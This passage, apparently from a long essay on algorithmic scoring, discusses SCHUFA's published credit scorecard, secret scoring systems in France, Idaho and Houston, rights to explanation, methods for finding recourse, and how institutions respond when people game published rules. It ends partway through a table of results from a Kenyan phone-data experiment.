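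The largest customers have been slow to switch, so the new score may account for a much smaller share of credit checks than of customers. The consumer in the example can correctly calculate a score of 706 and then be refused by a bank that still uses an old score with a secret formula. Jäger quotes Christine Steffen of the consumer advice centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, who considers the new procedure opaque in this respect because people do not know which score a company will apply.

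### The complaints

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) draws on cases that vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, collected from its members' advice centres between March and May 2026. It describes people whose rating fell when the system changed, although their finances and payment habits had stayed the same. Some went from "excellent" to "acceptable". A man with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts had a score of 695. Others asked SCHUFA for reasons and got general information about the procedure, or no answer.

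The federation warns that advisers picked out striking cases, which can't be used to estimate how common such problems are. The cases are still useful because they show several kinds of problem, and publishing the formula helps with only some of them.

The man with €300,000 can find his explanation in the table. None of the twelve criteria measures income or savings, so no amount of money in the bank would raise his score directly. He may reasonably think that this makes for a bad measure of whether he will pay his bills, and he can now say exactly what it leaves out. (Banks often check income and spending separately.)

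To find out why their rating fell, people would need to compare the old formula with the new one, but SCHUFA has published only the new one. It has told consumers that old and new scores are not directly comparable, which is true but does not explain the drop.

A third group understood the criteria and objected to them. One person complained of losing points for switching to cheaper providers, and another asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" SCHUFA answers that people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to get into payment difficulties. A 22-year-old objected that ordinary circumstances of being young count as risks in the score. SCHUFA points out that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or better. People can't easily argue like this about a secret formula, so in a sense these complaints are a sign that publication worked.

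### The scores that consumers do not see

In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA was selling more than the published score (summarised in Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). Since the summer of 2025 the company had offered lenders a separate mortgage score, which they requested about 300 times a week. Some large customers could also get information drawn from a pool of 40 criteria, such as how many loans a person has or how much they owe on loans and leases.

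SCHUFA's mortgage score uses different features and weights from its published score, and the company plans more special models, according to the trade publication IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026). The consumer federation and the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch criticised SCHUFA because consumers cannot follow these additional scores as they can the published one.

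dpa-AFX's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reported that the company rejected the accusations. SCHUFA's defence is that it never promised to offer only one score. The new score replaces the six industry scores, and the mortgage score was not one of them.

That is a fair account of what the reform covered, but the company's advertising claimed more. SCHUFA calls the new score "the world's first completely transparent score for creditworthiness checks". It says people can talk to their bank adviser on an equal footing because both see the same score. A mortgage applicant whose bank has bought the other score sees a different number from the adviser, and may prepare for the meeting with the wrong one. Three hundred requests a week is very few for a company of this size, but a mortgage is the largest loan most people ever take out.

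IT Finanzmagazin, which had welcomed the reform, accepts special models, since a bank that assessed a €500,000 mortgage in the same way as a €5,000 consumer loan would be doing its job badly. It objects to the secrecy, which it thinks will make SCHUFA lose the trust it had just begun to earn. This objection seems right to me, because SCHUFA could use several formulas and still publish them all, for example by printing a second table for mortgages. German courts are still working out how much the company has to explain about its scoring. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent four such cases back to Dresden, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported.

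### Secret scores in France, Idaho and Houston

The French family benefits agency, CNAF, uses a score to decide which households to investigate. The score comes from a logistic regression with about 40 features, and the agency calculates it every month for millions of households. Claimants could not see their scores or the weights. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net used freedom of information law to obtain the code of two older versions, which it published in 2023. CNAF refused to release the version then in use, arguing that releasing it would help people evade checks.

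The code showed that a household's score went up if it had a low income, received the minimum income benefit, lived in a deprived area or spent a large share of its income on rent. Working while receiving the allowance for disabled adults also raised the score. Because the score was a simple regression, the campaigners could calculate it for invented families and show which facts changed it, but only once they had the code. In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to stop the agency from using the score.

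Idaho used a regression-based tool to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2011 many of them learned that their budgets had fallen sharply. When they asked why, the state refused to reveal the formula and called it a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a federal judge ordered the state to hand the formula over.

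The tool turned out to be a spreadsheet. More seriously, its designers had thrown out about two thirds of the past records as incomplete or implausible and fitted the weights to the rest. In 2016 the court ruled that the tool was too unreliable and that the state had violated the participants' right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure. The state agreed in a settlement the following year to develop a new tool.

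Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a system owned by the software company SAS. It estimates how much a teacher has added to pupils' test results, using regression-type models of the pupils' earlier scores. The district used the ratings when deciding whether to dismiss teachers. SAS treated the equations and code as trade secrets, and even the district could not recalculate a rating. Teachers and their union sued in 2014.

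The public never saw the formula. The lawsuit did reveal that the district would not promptly correct a wrong rating, because this meant running the whole analysis again, which could change every other teacher's rating. In 2017 a federal judge rejected some of the teachers' claims but allowed the due process claim to go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The parties then settled, and Houston agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

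Publishing the equations alone would not have let a Houston teacher check a rating, because calculating it also required the test results of thousands of other teachers' pupils. SCHUFA's scorecard is much easier to check, because a person's total depends only on their own record.

### What a published formula leaves out

SCHUFA's table does not show whether the points are justified. Twenty years at the same address earn 94 points, and SCHUFA says that the statistics support this. To check, an outsider would need the records the company used to fit the weights, or at least the default rates of people who had moved recently and people who had not. Serious design mistakes can also be invisible in the formula. In Idaho, nobody could have learned from the weights alone that most of the records were missing.

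SCHUFA's old scores were percentages, which the company replaced with points for the sake of clarity. The points are easier to add up, but a consumer with 706 points does not learn how many people with that score fail to pay. A short table of past default rates by score would show this without making the score harder to calculate.

SCHUFA's table also omits the threshold. SCHUFA calculates the score, and each lender, shop or phone company decides what score it requires and what else it considers. The consumer in the example may be acceptable to a phone company but 20 points short of a bank's threshold, and neither company has to include its threshold in the table. The consumer federation asks how people can find out how the score affected whether they got a loan or a contract. In the French system, the threshold also depends on how many households the agency has the staff to visit.

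Finally, a published formula does not show why its designers chose to predict one outcome rather than another. The French agency used its score to fight fraud, but the models predicted overpayments, many of which result from honest mistakes on complicated forms. A claimant who knew every weight could calculate the score and still not know why the agency treated a likely mistake as grounds for suspicion. SCHUFA predicts whether people will pay their debts, and landlords use its information to choose tenants. Whoever decides to use the score has to judge whether someone who has just changed address twice should find it harder to rent a flat, because the table of points does not settle that.

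## Reasons, disputes and ways to change the outcome

A consumer can now calculate a SCHUFA score of 706, but someone a bank has turned down usually wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and what would change the answer next time. Philosophers disagree about whether institutions owe people this information. How easily a linear rule can supply it depends mostly on arithmetic.

### Do institutions owe people reasons?

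The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people have a right to an explanation because they need reasons for what she calls informed self-advocacy. By this she means being able to have a say in the rules, plan how to meet them, and get mistakes and unfair decisions corrected.

An interest has to be important and widespread to justify a right, and protecting it must not burden others too much. Vredenburgh thinks informed self-advocacy matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and in which some people make rules for others. Courts, welfare offices and the credit system are much harder to avoid than a club. If such an institution can punish or exclude people, they need to know what it requires of them to have a fair chance to comply.

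Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer the objection that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong, which auditors can collect without explaining decisions to anyone. Behm applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination based on Behm's bipolar disorder and complained to the federal agency for equal employment. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they cannot tell from "red" alone whether the test measures anything relevant to the job. If the employer has to say why it thinks the test is relevant, applicants can dispute its reasons.

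To keep the cost down, Vredenburgh asks only for a general description of the rules and the reasons behind them, along with free experts who can help people use it, as caseworkers do in some welfare offices. An institution may therefore use a black box to make decisions and describe it with a simpler set of rules. She is stricter about high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute things people are entitled to. For these decisions, the right to explanation excludes opaque procedures if people have no chance to learn how to comply.

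Vredenburgh's argument supports linear rules only if simplified descriptions of black boxes are not good enough. She accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful, and Rudin objected that a simplified description will be false for some people, who cannot tell that it is. An institution that publishes its scorecard avoids this problem because people can read the rule itself.

Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or badly targeted, according to MINT Research's summary of their paper, *No right to an explanation* (2025). They accept that explanations sometimes matter and want a more precise account of when they do.

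### The comparison with human decisions

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics of algorithms demand more transparency than any person can provide. Judges and loan officers give reasons, but they often do not know what really influenced them and may make up a justification afterwards. Appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was believable, so much of that reasoning is beyond review. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that people should expect roughly the same from an algorithm as from an official, which is a short account of which factors counted and how much.

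Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise seems weak to me. Nobody can make a judge's brain more readable, but a lender can choose a scorecard over a boosted model, so it makes sense to ask for more openness where it is available. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

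Zerilli and colleagues want the standard of explanation to rise with the stakes, for people and machines alike. The French benefits agency scores millions of households every month, which seems to call for a strict standard. Even their modest standard favours linear rules, because a scorecard shows exactly how much each factor counted, while with a black box this has to be estimated using a second method.

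The philosopher Alex John London puts proven accuracy ahead of explanation, and uses medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. But surgeons performed radical mastectomies on women with breast cancer because a plausible theory implied that they should remove as much tissue as possible, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London therefore wants hospitals to test each system thoroughly on the exact task it will perform. A hospital that prefers a simpler but less accurate diagnostic model puts its patients at risk.

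This argument is convincing for a diagnosis, where doctor and patient want the same thing and a later test can often show who was right. A lender, however, can properly test its model only on the applicants it accepted. An applicant also can't tell from a good average result whether the lender has confused their file with someone else's. Where the weights express priorities, as in Denver's choice of police bullets, there may be no correct answer to measure accuracy against.

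London's argument is still a good objection to giving up a lot of accuracy for readable reasons. With a less accurate rule, lenders refuse more people who would have repaid, and a clear letter explaining the refusal does little to make up for that.

### What a refused person can dispute

The student who scored 39 points and missed the bursary by one point could object in four ways:

| Disputed part | The student's argument | Result | Who else it affects |
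|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The college recorded a failed course by mistake | 43 points instead of 39 | Nobody, as long as the threshold is fixed |
| Weight | A failed course should cost 3 points instead of 4 | 40 points instead of 39 | Everyone who has failed a course |
| Threshold | 39 points should be enough | The student passes | Everyone with at least 39 but fewer than 40 points |
| Target | The money should go to students who need it most | A different rule | All applicants |

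An input is the easiest part of the decision to dispute. The student needs only a transcript, and the college can correct one file without changing its policy. The college could also correct the file and rerun an opaque model, but with the published formula the student can calculate before complaining that the error changed the score by 4 points and that correcting it would reverse the decision.

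To dispute a weight, the student would normally need the records the college used to fit its formula. But because of the flat maximum, a rule that deducts 3 points may well predict as accurately as one that deducts 4. If so, the college cannot defend the refusal as required by the data. It can still say that it had to set a cutoff somewhere, and that other weights would have left other students one point short.

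People can also dispute how an institution calculates a feature. Vredenburgh describes an Australian system that looked for welfare debts by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months and lived on benefits for the other six. The system would have recorded an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work, and could have sent this person a mistaken debt notice. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own case.

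### The error in Glenn Rodríguez's form

In July 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had gone ten years in prison without a disciplinary infraction and had a job and a place to stay waiting. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that the board cited a "high risk" score from COMPAS, a tool whose weights are secret. Neither Rodríguez nor the board knew how the company behind COMPAS had calculated the score.

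Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the inputs. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), he could not explain how it had affected his score without knowing the weights, and could not persuade anyone to correct it. In Washington Monthly's account, however, he was able to show that the wrong answer mattered. He went back to the parole board in 2017 with the same score, argued for parole despite it, and left prison in mid-May.

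With a published table of points, Rodríguez and the board could have subtracted the points for the wrong answer in a minute. But secrecy was only part of the problem, because somebody with access to the system could have corrected the answer and recalculated the score without revealing any weights. Apparently nobody was required to do so. As Vredenburgh notes, people can't use an explanation to overturn a decision without an appeals process, which is of little use to them if they don't know whether they should appeal.

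Mistakes like this one are likely on long forms. Suppose a form has 130 items and the person filling it in has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance that every item is right is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27%, so about 73% of such forms would contain at least one error. That share would be 11% with SCHUFA's twelve criteria and 3% with the bursary's three features.

Someone checking a form will probably notice a wrong entry among three but could easily miss one among 130. Many errors on the COMPAS questionnaire would be harmless, however, because most of its items do not enter the risk score. Each item on a long form may also carry less weight.

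### How a lender picks the main reasons

American lenders have to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. A lender with a scorecard can find them by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant. If xⱼ is the applicant's value for feature j and rⱼ the reference value, the shortfall is

wⱼ × (rⱼ − xⱼ),

and the letter lists the features with the largest shortfalls.

The result depends on the reference. The student with 39 points got 27 for grades, 16 for attendance and −4 for a failed course. The college could compare this with a perfect record, with the average applicant, or with the average of those who only just won a bursary. (The last two are invented.)

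| Reference and its points | Shortfall in grades | Shortfall in attendance | Shortfall from failed courses | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record: 30, 20, 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Attendance and failed course, tied |
| Average applicant: 21, 11, −2 | −6 | −5 | 2 | Failed course |
| Average narrow winner: 24, 19, −3 | −3 | 3 | 1 | Attendance |

All three answers are correct. Compared with the average applicant, this student's only weakness is having failed one course, when the average is half a course. Compared with applicants who only just won, attendance matters most. SHAP gives the same ranking as the second row because, for a linear score, it measures each factor's contribution relative to the average.

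The narrow winners are probably the most useful reference for a student asking why others got the money, because the student's shortfalls against them add up to exactly the missing point. Whichever reference the college uses, it should name it. Students who have the formula can also make any other comparison they like.

In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) criticise American refusal notices because a main reason given may be something the applicant cannot change. The same criticism applies to the German scorecard. Compared with a perfect score, the invented SCHUFA consumer with 706 points loses 88 points for having moved recently, 57 for having no credit card and 55 for having no mortgage. None of these is easy to change. But if this person avoids new inquiries, accounts and cards for a year, two smaller items on the list restore 63 of the 70 points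 needed to reach the best class. More time at the same address may add the remaining 7.

### Finding the cheapest change

Recourse is a change within a person's power that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. Ustun and colleagues treat the search for it as an optimisation problem. If x is the person's record, a the change to it, w the weights and t the threshold, the problem is to

minimise cost(a; x), subject to w·(x + a) ≥ t and a ∈ A(x).

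A(x) is the set of changes that this person could make. It excludes impossible changes, such as getting younger, losing a doctorate or holding half a credit card. The software lists the possible new values of each changeable feature and the effort each would take. An integer-programming solver, of the kind that finds optimal scorecards, then either finds the combination that reaches the threshold with the least effort or proves that no permitted change is enough. In the experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

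For the student with 39 points, the costs in hours of work might look like this:

| Change | Points gained | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the grade average from 9.0 to 9.4 | 1.2 | 40 |
| Move from the eighth to the ninth attendance decile | 2 | 15 |
| Retake the failed course and have it deleted | 4 | 60 |

Improving attendance takes the fewest hours. If the student looks after a child during the day, so that one more decile of attendance takes 50 hours, improving grades takes less time. The college doesn't know every student's circumstances, so it would do better to list several options than to recommend one.

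For a simple sum, people can often check by hand whether recourse exists by setting every changeable feature to its best value. Suppose the college does not allow students to retake courses. A student who has failed three courses can then get at most 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 points, even with perfect grades and attendance, which is not enough. The college might not notice this until someone does the sum.

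The proof that a person has no recourse covers only the changes the auditor allows. If the auditor assumes that nobody can raise their income by more than 10%, the solver may report that a person has no recourse when a better-paid job would change the decision. Ustun and colleagues therefore recommend generous limits, with large penalties for drastic changes.

One proposal is to measure the difficulty of a change by how far it would move a person relative to others. Under one such formula, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts as about six and a half times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. This is a reasonable default, but it treats all features as equally hard to change unless an expert adjusts it.

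### What the credit experiments found

Ustun and colleagues tried the method on data about 30,000 credit card customers. One refused person's options included a latest payment of $790 instead of nothing, a zero balance in four of the last six months instead of one, and a $515 payment combined with two zero-balance months.

They fitted nine logistic regressions to these data, with increasingly strong penalties that push weights to zero. Stronger penalties hardly affected accuracy, but they left some refused people with no way to be accepted, whereas everyone had one under weak penalties. Among those who could still be accepted, the median person had to move some feature by at least 39 percentiles under a strong penalty, compared with 20 under a weak one.

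People had no recourse because the models used a feature recording whether they had *ever* defaulted. A lender could instead use a feature that records only recent defaults. The strong penalties also removed changeable features from the formula. Ustun and colleagues do not claim that this always happens, but a short scorecard may offer fewer ways to pass because it uses fewer features.

A second experiment used records of 150,000 borrowers to train two models, one on all ages and the other without people under 35. Both were set to approve 10% of people. To be approved, the median young adult refused by the first model had to change some feature by at least 14 percentiles, compared with at least 66 under the second. Lenders often have few records of young people, so a gap like this could easily occur in practice.

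The easiest change is not always sensible. For a 28-year-old, the changes listed under the model trained on all ages included making one more payment 60 to 89 days late. The data count late payments in several overlapping categories, so one of the weights probably had a surprising sign. A lender that copied this into a letter would be advising a borrower to pay late. Someone has to check the list, and preferably the weights too. Some suggested changes may also improve the score without making repayment more likely, a problem related to gaming.

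### When nothing can change the score

Ustun and colleagues stress that even a simple, fully published rule can leave people without recourse. ProPublica's *An algorithm deemed this nearly blind 70-year-old prisoner a “moderate risk”* (2025) reports that Louisiana law bars prisoners from parole on the basis of a risk tool called TIGER, which relies on facts they cannot change and does not count their efforts at rehabilitation. Calvin Alexander, aged 70 and nearly blind, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record, but he was no longer eligible for parole. If he had the formula, he could check the state's arithmetic but could not improve the result.

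Designers often have reason to include unchangeable facts, because they can make predictions more accurate and people cannot manipulate them. For scores that predict crime from age and criminal history, Ustun and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that a defendant rated high-risk should be able to get a different result with a clean record. Otherwise, some people would be rated high-risk because of their age alone.

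The bail scorecard built from age and missed court dates passes a similar test. It gives at most 3 points for age, and judges would set bail only at 3.5 points or more, so every defendant who has never missed a court date would be released without bail. But defendants cannot undo a missed date, so a 35-year-old with two, who has 4 points, would have to post bail at every new arrest until age 51.

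### Counterfactual explanations of black boxes

A bank can also look for such changes without a linear rule. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to a person's record, such as one missed payment fewer, that would have led a black box to a different output. The search looks for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

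where f is the black box, y′ the desired output and d the distance between the two records. The number λ sets how strongly the search insists on reaching the desired output.

Ustun and colleagues point out that the method might tell an applicant to change something unchangeable. They also say it considers only changes that lead to records already in the training data, so a failed search does not prove that no change would work. They considered extending their own method to black-box models by fitting a linear approximation around each applicant, as LIME does. The extended method might also find useful changes, but it could no longer prove that no change would work.

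If a black box uses only a few yes-or-no features, the bank can try every combination. Twenty features give about a million combinations, which is manageable, but 40 give about a trillion. Cleverer searches can rule out many combinations at once, as they do for scorecards, so a proof is possible for a black box, though much easier to get for a linear rule.

Progress towards acceptance is also easier to see with a linear rule. Under the college's hypothetical black box, a student with poor grades and poor attendance who spends a year improving their attendance still gets 45%, and can't see that they are halfway to acceptance. Each extra decile adds 2 points under the bursary formula, whatever the student's grades.

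With either kind of model, the advice holds only while the model stays the same. If a bank tells someone to wait a year and then changes its model after eight months, the person may have waited for nothing. The bank could avoid this by promising to apply the old model for a stated period to people who follow its advice.

Vredenburgh wants institutions to explain both their decision rule and what generally causes the outcome they care about, such as repaying a loan. Someone who learns that an emergency fund helps people through a job loss can use that advice with any lender, whereas a counterfactual applies to only one model. But following the general advice doesn't guarantee that the bank will approve the loan.

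### When there are only so many places

Advice about recourse can be correct for one applicant but wrong if several follow it. Say the college has money for three bursaries and five students apply, so two will miss out however much they all improve. They have 46, 44, 43, 41 and 39 points, and the college tells the last two that they needed 43. A year later both have 44, and the other three scores are unchanged. The threshold is now 44, so the student with 43, who won last time, gets nothing, and the three students with 44 compete for the two bursaries left after the student with 46.

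*Actionable Recourse in Competitive Environments* models this over many rounds, in which rejected candidates raise the features they can change. In the basic version of the model, the effort needed to reach the current threshold is

Δ² / (2‖w_A‖²),

where Δ is the number of points missing and ‖w_A‖ the combined size of the weights on changeable features. Someone who is 4 points short therefore needs four times as much effort as someone who is 2 points short. If the changeable features have no weight, no effort is enough.

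In the simulation, candidates cannot change their grade average but can raise their GRE score, up to a maximum of 340. Rejected candidates improve quickly for about 20 rounds. Over the next 20, progress slows as they approach the maximum, where each extra point takes more effort. The paper calls this "involution", meaning that everyone works harder, the standard rises, and further work brings smaller and smaller gains.

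The paper also concludes that competition can widen the gap between winners and losers. In the model, the institution resets its weights each round to match the average profile of those it has just selected, so the winners determine how everyone else has to change. In one possible final state, only unchangeable features count and the losers can no longer improve their scores. This result depends heavily on how the model sets the weights. The Chilean universities announce theirs in advance, and many lenders fit theirs to repayments, so I would not expect the gap to widen in the same way there. The rising threshold requires only a limited number of places, not this assumption about the weights.

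If better grades mean that students have learned more, the extra work benefits them even if they miss the bursary. But the college cannot promise anyone that 43 points will be enough next year. It can publish the thresholds from the last few years, or set aside some bursaries for people who reach an announced target.

Even the bursary with a fixed threshold of 40 has some of this problem, because it scores attendance in deciles. Only a tenth of students can be in the top decile, so when one student moves up, another must move down. If the college gave points for the percentage of classes attended instead, every student's score could rise at once.

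## Gaming a published rule

A student who is one point short of the bursary can go to more classes and move up an attendance decile. If the college records attendance with a sign-in sheet at the door, the student can also sign in and leave. Either way the score rises by 2 points.

Improvement means changing a feature in a way that also makes the outcome (for the bursary, finishing the course) more likely, while gaming raises only the score. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books their parents own, because children from homes with many books tend to do better. Parents who know this can fill the attic with unread books. The paper counts only methods that break no rules as gaming. Signing in and leaving probably does break a rule, but it also makes the score a worse predictor of finishing. Real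 attendance can do the same if, as discussed earlier, going to class does not itself help anyone finish.

The French benefits agency said it kept its formula secret because of the risk of evasion, and there is evidence that such fears can be justified. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Colombia, where local officials learned how the state decided eligibility for social programmes. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, after a census included a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to seem poorer.

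### The cheapest points

Someone who wants to pass with as little effort as possible looks for the most points per hour. For each feature, that is its weight divided by the hours it takes to raise the feature by one unit. The first row here is new, and the other costs are those of the student with 39 points from the earlier example:

| Change | Points gained | Hours | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
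| Sign in and leave, up one decile | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Attend, up one decile | 2 | 15 | 0.13 |
| Retake the failed course and have it deleted | 4 | 60 | 0.07 |
| Raise the grade average by 0.4 | 1.2 | 40 | 0.03 |

This student needs three hours of signing in. Another student, with a grade average of 7, attendance in the eighth decile and one failed course, has 33 points. Signing in can add only 4 points, because only two deciles remain above the eighth, so this student would also have to retake the course, for a total of 66 hours. If the bursary is worth 50 hours of work to this student, it makes sense to do nothing. Gaming is therefore most common just below the threshold.

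The college cannot solve the problem by changing the weight on attendance, because real and fake attendance always earn the same points. Working on grades would become a better way to gain points than signing in only if the college cut the weight from 2 to below 0.09, and attendance would then hardly count. Taking attendance again at the end of each class would work better, because faking it would then take as long as attending.

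Some features are easy to change and hard to check. Nielsen and colleagues found that the programmes Danish applicants list, and the order they list them in, help predict who will graduate. But applicants could change their lists if the lists affected admission.

### How an institution can respond

Hardt and colleagues treat gaming as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury is the institution, and moves first by publishing a rule f. Contestant, who stands for the applicants, then changes each record x to a new record Δ(x), at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)). Acceptance counts as +1 and refusal as −1, so an applicant's payoff is

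f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

An applicant gains 2 by turning a refusal into an acceptance, and so changes their record only if doing so costs less than 2. Jury wants its decision on the changed record to be the right one for the original record. Since Jury knows the costs, it can work out how applicants will respond to any rule and choose the rule that will work best after they respond.

Suppose the college wants to fund all students with at least 40 genuine points and no others, and every student can fake up to 4 points. With a threshold of 40, everyone with at least 36 genuine points gets a bursary. If the college raises the threshold to 44, students with 40 genuine points can still reach it by faking 4, and those with fewer can't, so the bursaries go to the students the college wants to fund.

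In achieving this, the college has harmed honest students, because someone with 41 genuine points now has to fake 3 more. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) makes the same point about fully qualified people. The institution could have recognised them as qualified, but they have to make an extra effort because others might game the rule.

The higher threshold also picks the right people only if everyone can fake equally well. A student who already goes to every class can't fake any more attendance. This student would lose the bursary with 42 genuine points, while a student with 40 genuine points who fakes 4 more would get it.

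How hard it is to find the best rule depends on the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for what they call separable costs,

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

where one number describes the record a person starts with and another the record they end up with. Going from 50 books to 100, for example, costs the price of the extra books. For arbitrary costs, even finding a rule close to the best one is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes the search for the best possible rule as intractable. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, the method of Hardt and colleagues beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the estimated costs were only roughly right.

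### Rewarding study instead of cheating

This model treats every change people make as gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, object that an institution often wants people to respond to its rule by improving. A rule whose result people cannot influence, like the Louisiana parole tool, prevents gaming but gives them no reason to improve.

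Their example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. With some invented numbers, an hour of each has these effects:

| One hour of | Test | Homework | Grade from the test alone | Grade from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
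| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |

Cheating is the best strategy if only the test counts, but studying is best if the test carries between one third and two thirds of the weight, for example when both components count equally.

Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. A student who spends half an hour on each gains 2.5 points on both marks, more than an hour of studying adds to either. No rule that rewards higher marks, however complicated, can then make studying the best choice.

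Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this holds in general. A person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions, with xⱼ the effort spent on action j. The institution sees only the features

Fᵢ = fᵢ(α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + …),

where αⱼᵢ is how much action j contributes to feature i, and each function fᵢ rises with effort but never at an increasing rate. They consider monotone rules, under which someone with higher values on every feature never gets a worse result. If any monotone rule can get people to divide their effort in a certain way, then a linear rule can too.

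One half of the proof is the argument about cheating and copying. Every monotone rule fails if people can raise their features by moving effort from the actions the institution wants to other actions. The other half shows that if no such swap exists, some set of weights makes the wanted actions people's best option. So if any monotone rule works, no such swap exists, and a linear rule with suitable weights works too.

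This gives institutions a reason besides readability to use linear rules. A more complex monotone model may predict better, but a weighted sum can encourage any kind of effort that the complex model can. However, the weights that encourage studying may not be the ones that predict best. People who can cheat more easily than others may also need different weights.

The theorem does not apply directly to a fixed cut-off, because it requires that people can always improve their result by raising some feature. A student who already has the required 40 points has no reason to study for more. The theorem also does not cover rules that are not monotone, such as the earlier one that rewards only a middle band of scores.

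*Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* considers an institution that does not know all the ways people could change their features, and compares rules by their worst possible outcomes. For any non-linear rule, some linear rule has at least as good a worst-case guarantee, although finding the best linear rule is generally NP-hard.

An institution must also consider what its rule discourages. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child welfare tool that takes into account whether a family has used food stamps or public housing. Families may avoid help they need because they fear a high risk score.

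### The Kenya experiment

Most of this theory assumes the institution knows how hard it is for people to change each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this difficulty in Nairobi and built linear rules that took it into account. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 facts about how each person used their phone. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a small loan. The researchers were not allowed to lend money, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income.

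The researchers first observed how people used their phones when this did not affect their pay. Then they offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call in a week. In the earlier version of the paper, they also describe using focus groups to find the best ways to change each behaviour, then discussing those ways with the participants.

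The model assumes that changing a behaviour by d units costs ½cd², so someone who earns β per unit changes it by β/c. For texts sent, c was 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text would produce about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per call would produce only about two more calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

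An ordinary regression looks for the weights that best predict the outcome from people's usual behaviour x. The robust version uses the behaviour it expects once the rule is in force, and minimises

Σ (yᵢ − α − β·(xᵢ + β/cᵢ))²,

where yᵢ is what the payment to person i should have been and α is a constant. If everyone changed their behaviour by the same amount, the constant could correct for it. The difficulty is that some people change theirs more than others, so part of the score ends up measuring who is good at gaming. The robust method reduces this problem, usually by giving less weight to features that are easy to change. These are the two rules for predicting income, with weights in cents:

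| Behaviour in a week | Cost c | Ordinary weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received, 6–10 pm | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings a week if the app predicted, for instance, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person an ordinary or a robust rule, and either kept it hidden or disclosed it with a calculator for trying out different behaviours. In one example of the wording, from the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), the payment was 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 evening texts, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. The researchers used whole numbers because people in focus groups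 had trouble with decimals.

The table gives the typical error in the weekly payments (the root mean squared error), over all the characteristics the app tried to predict:

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
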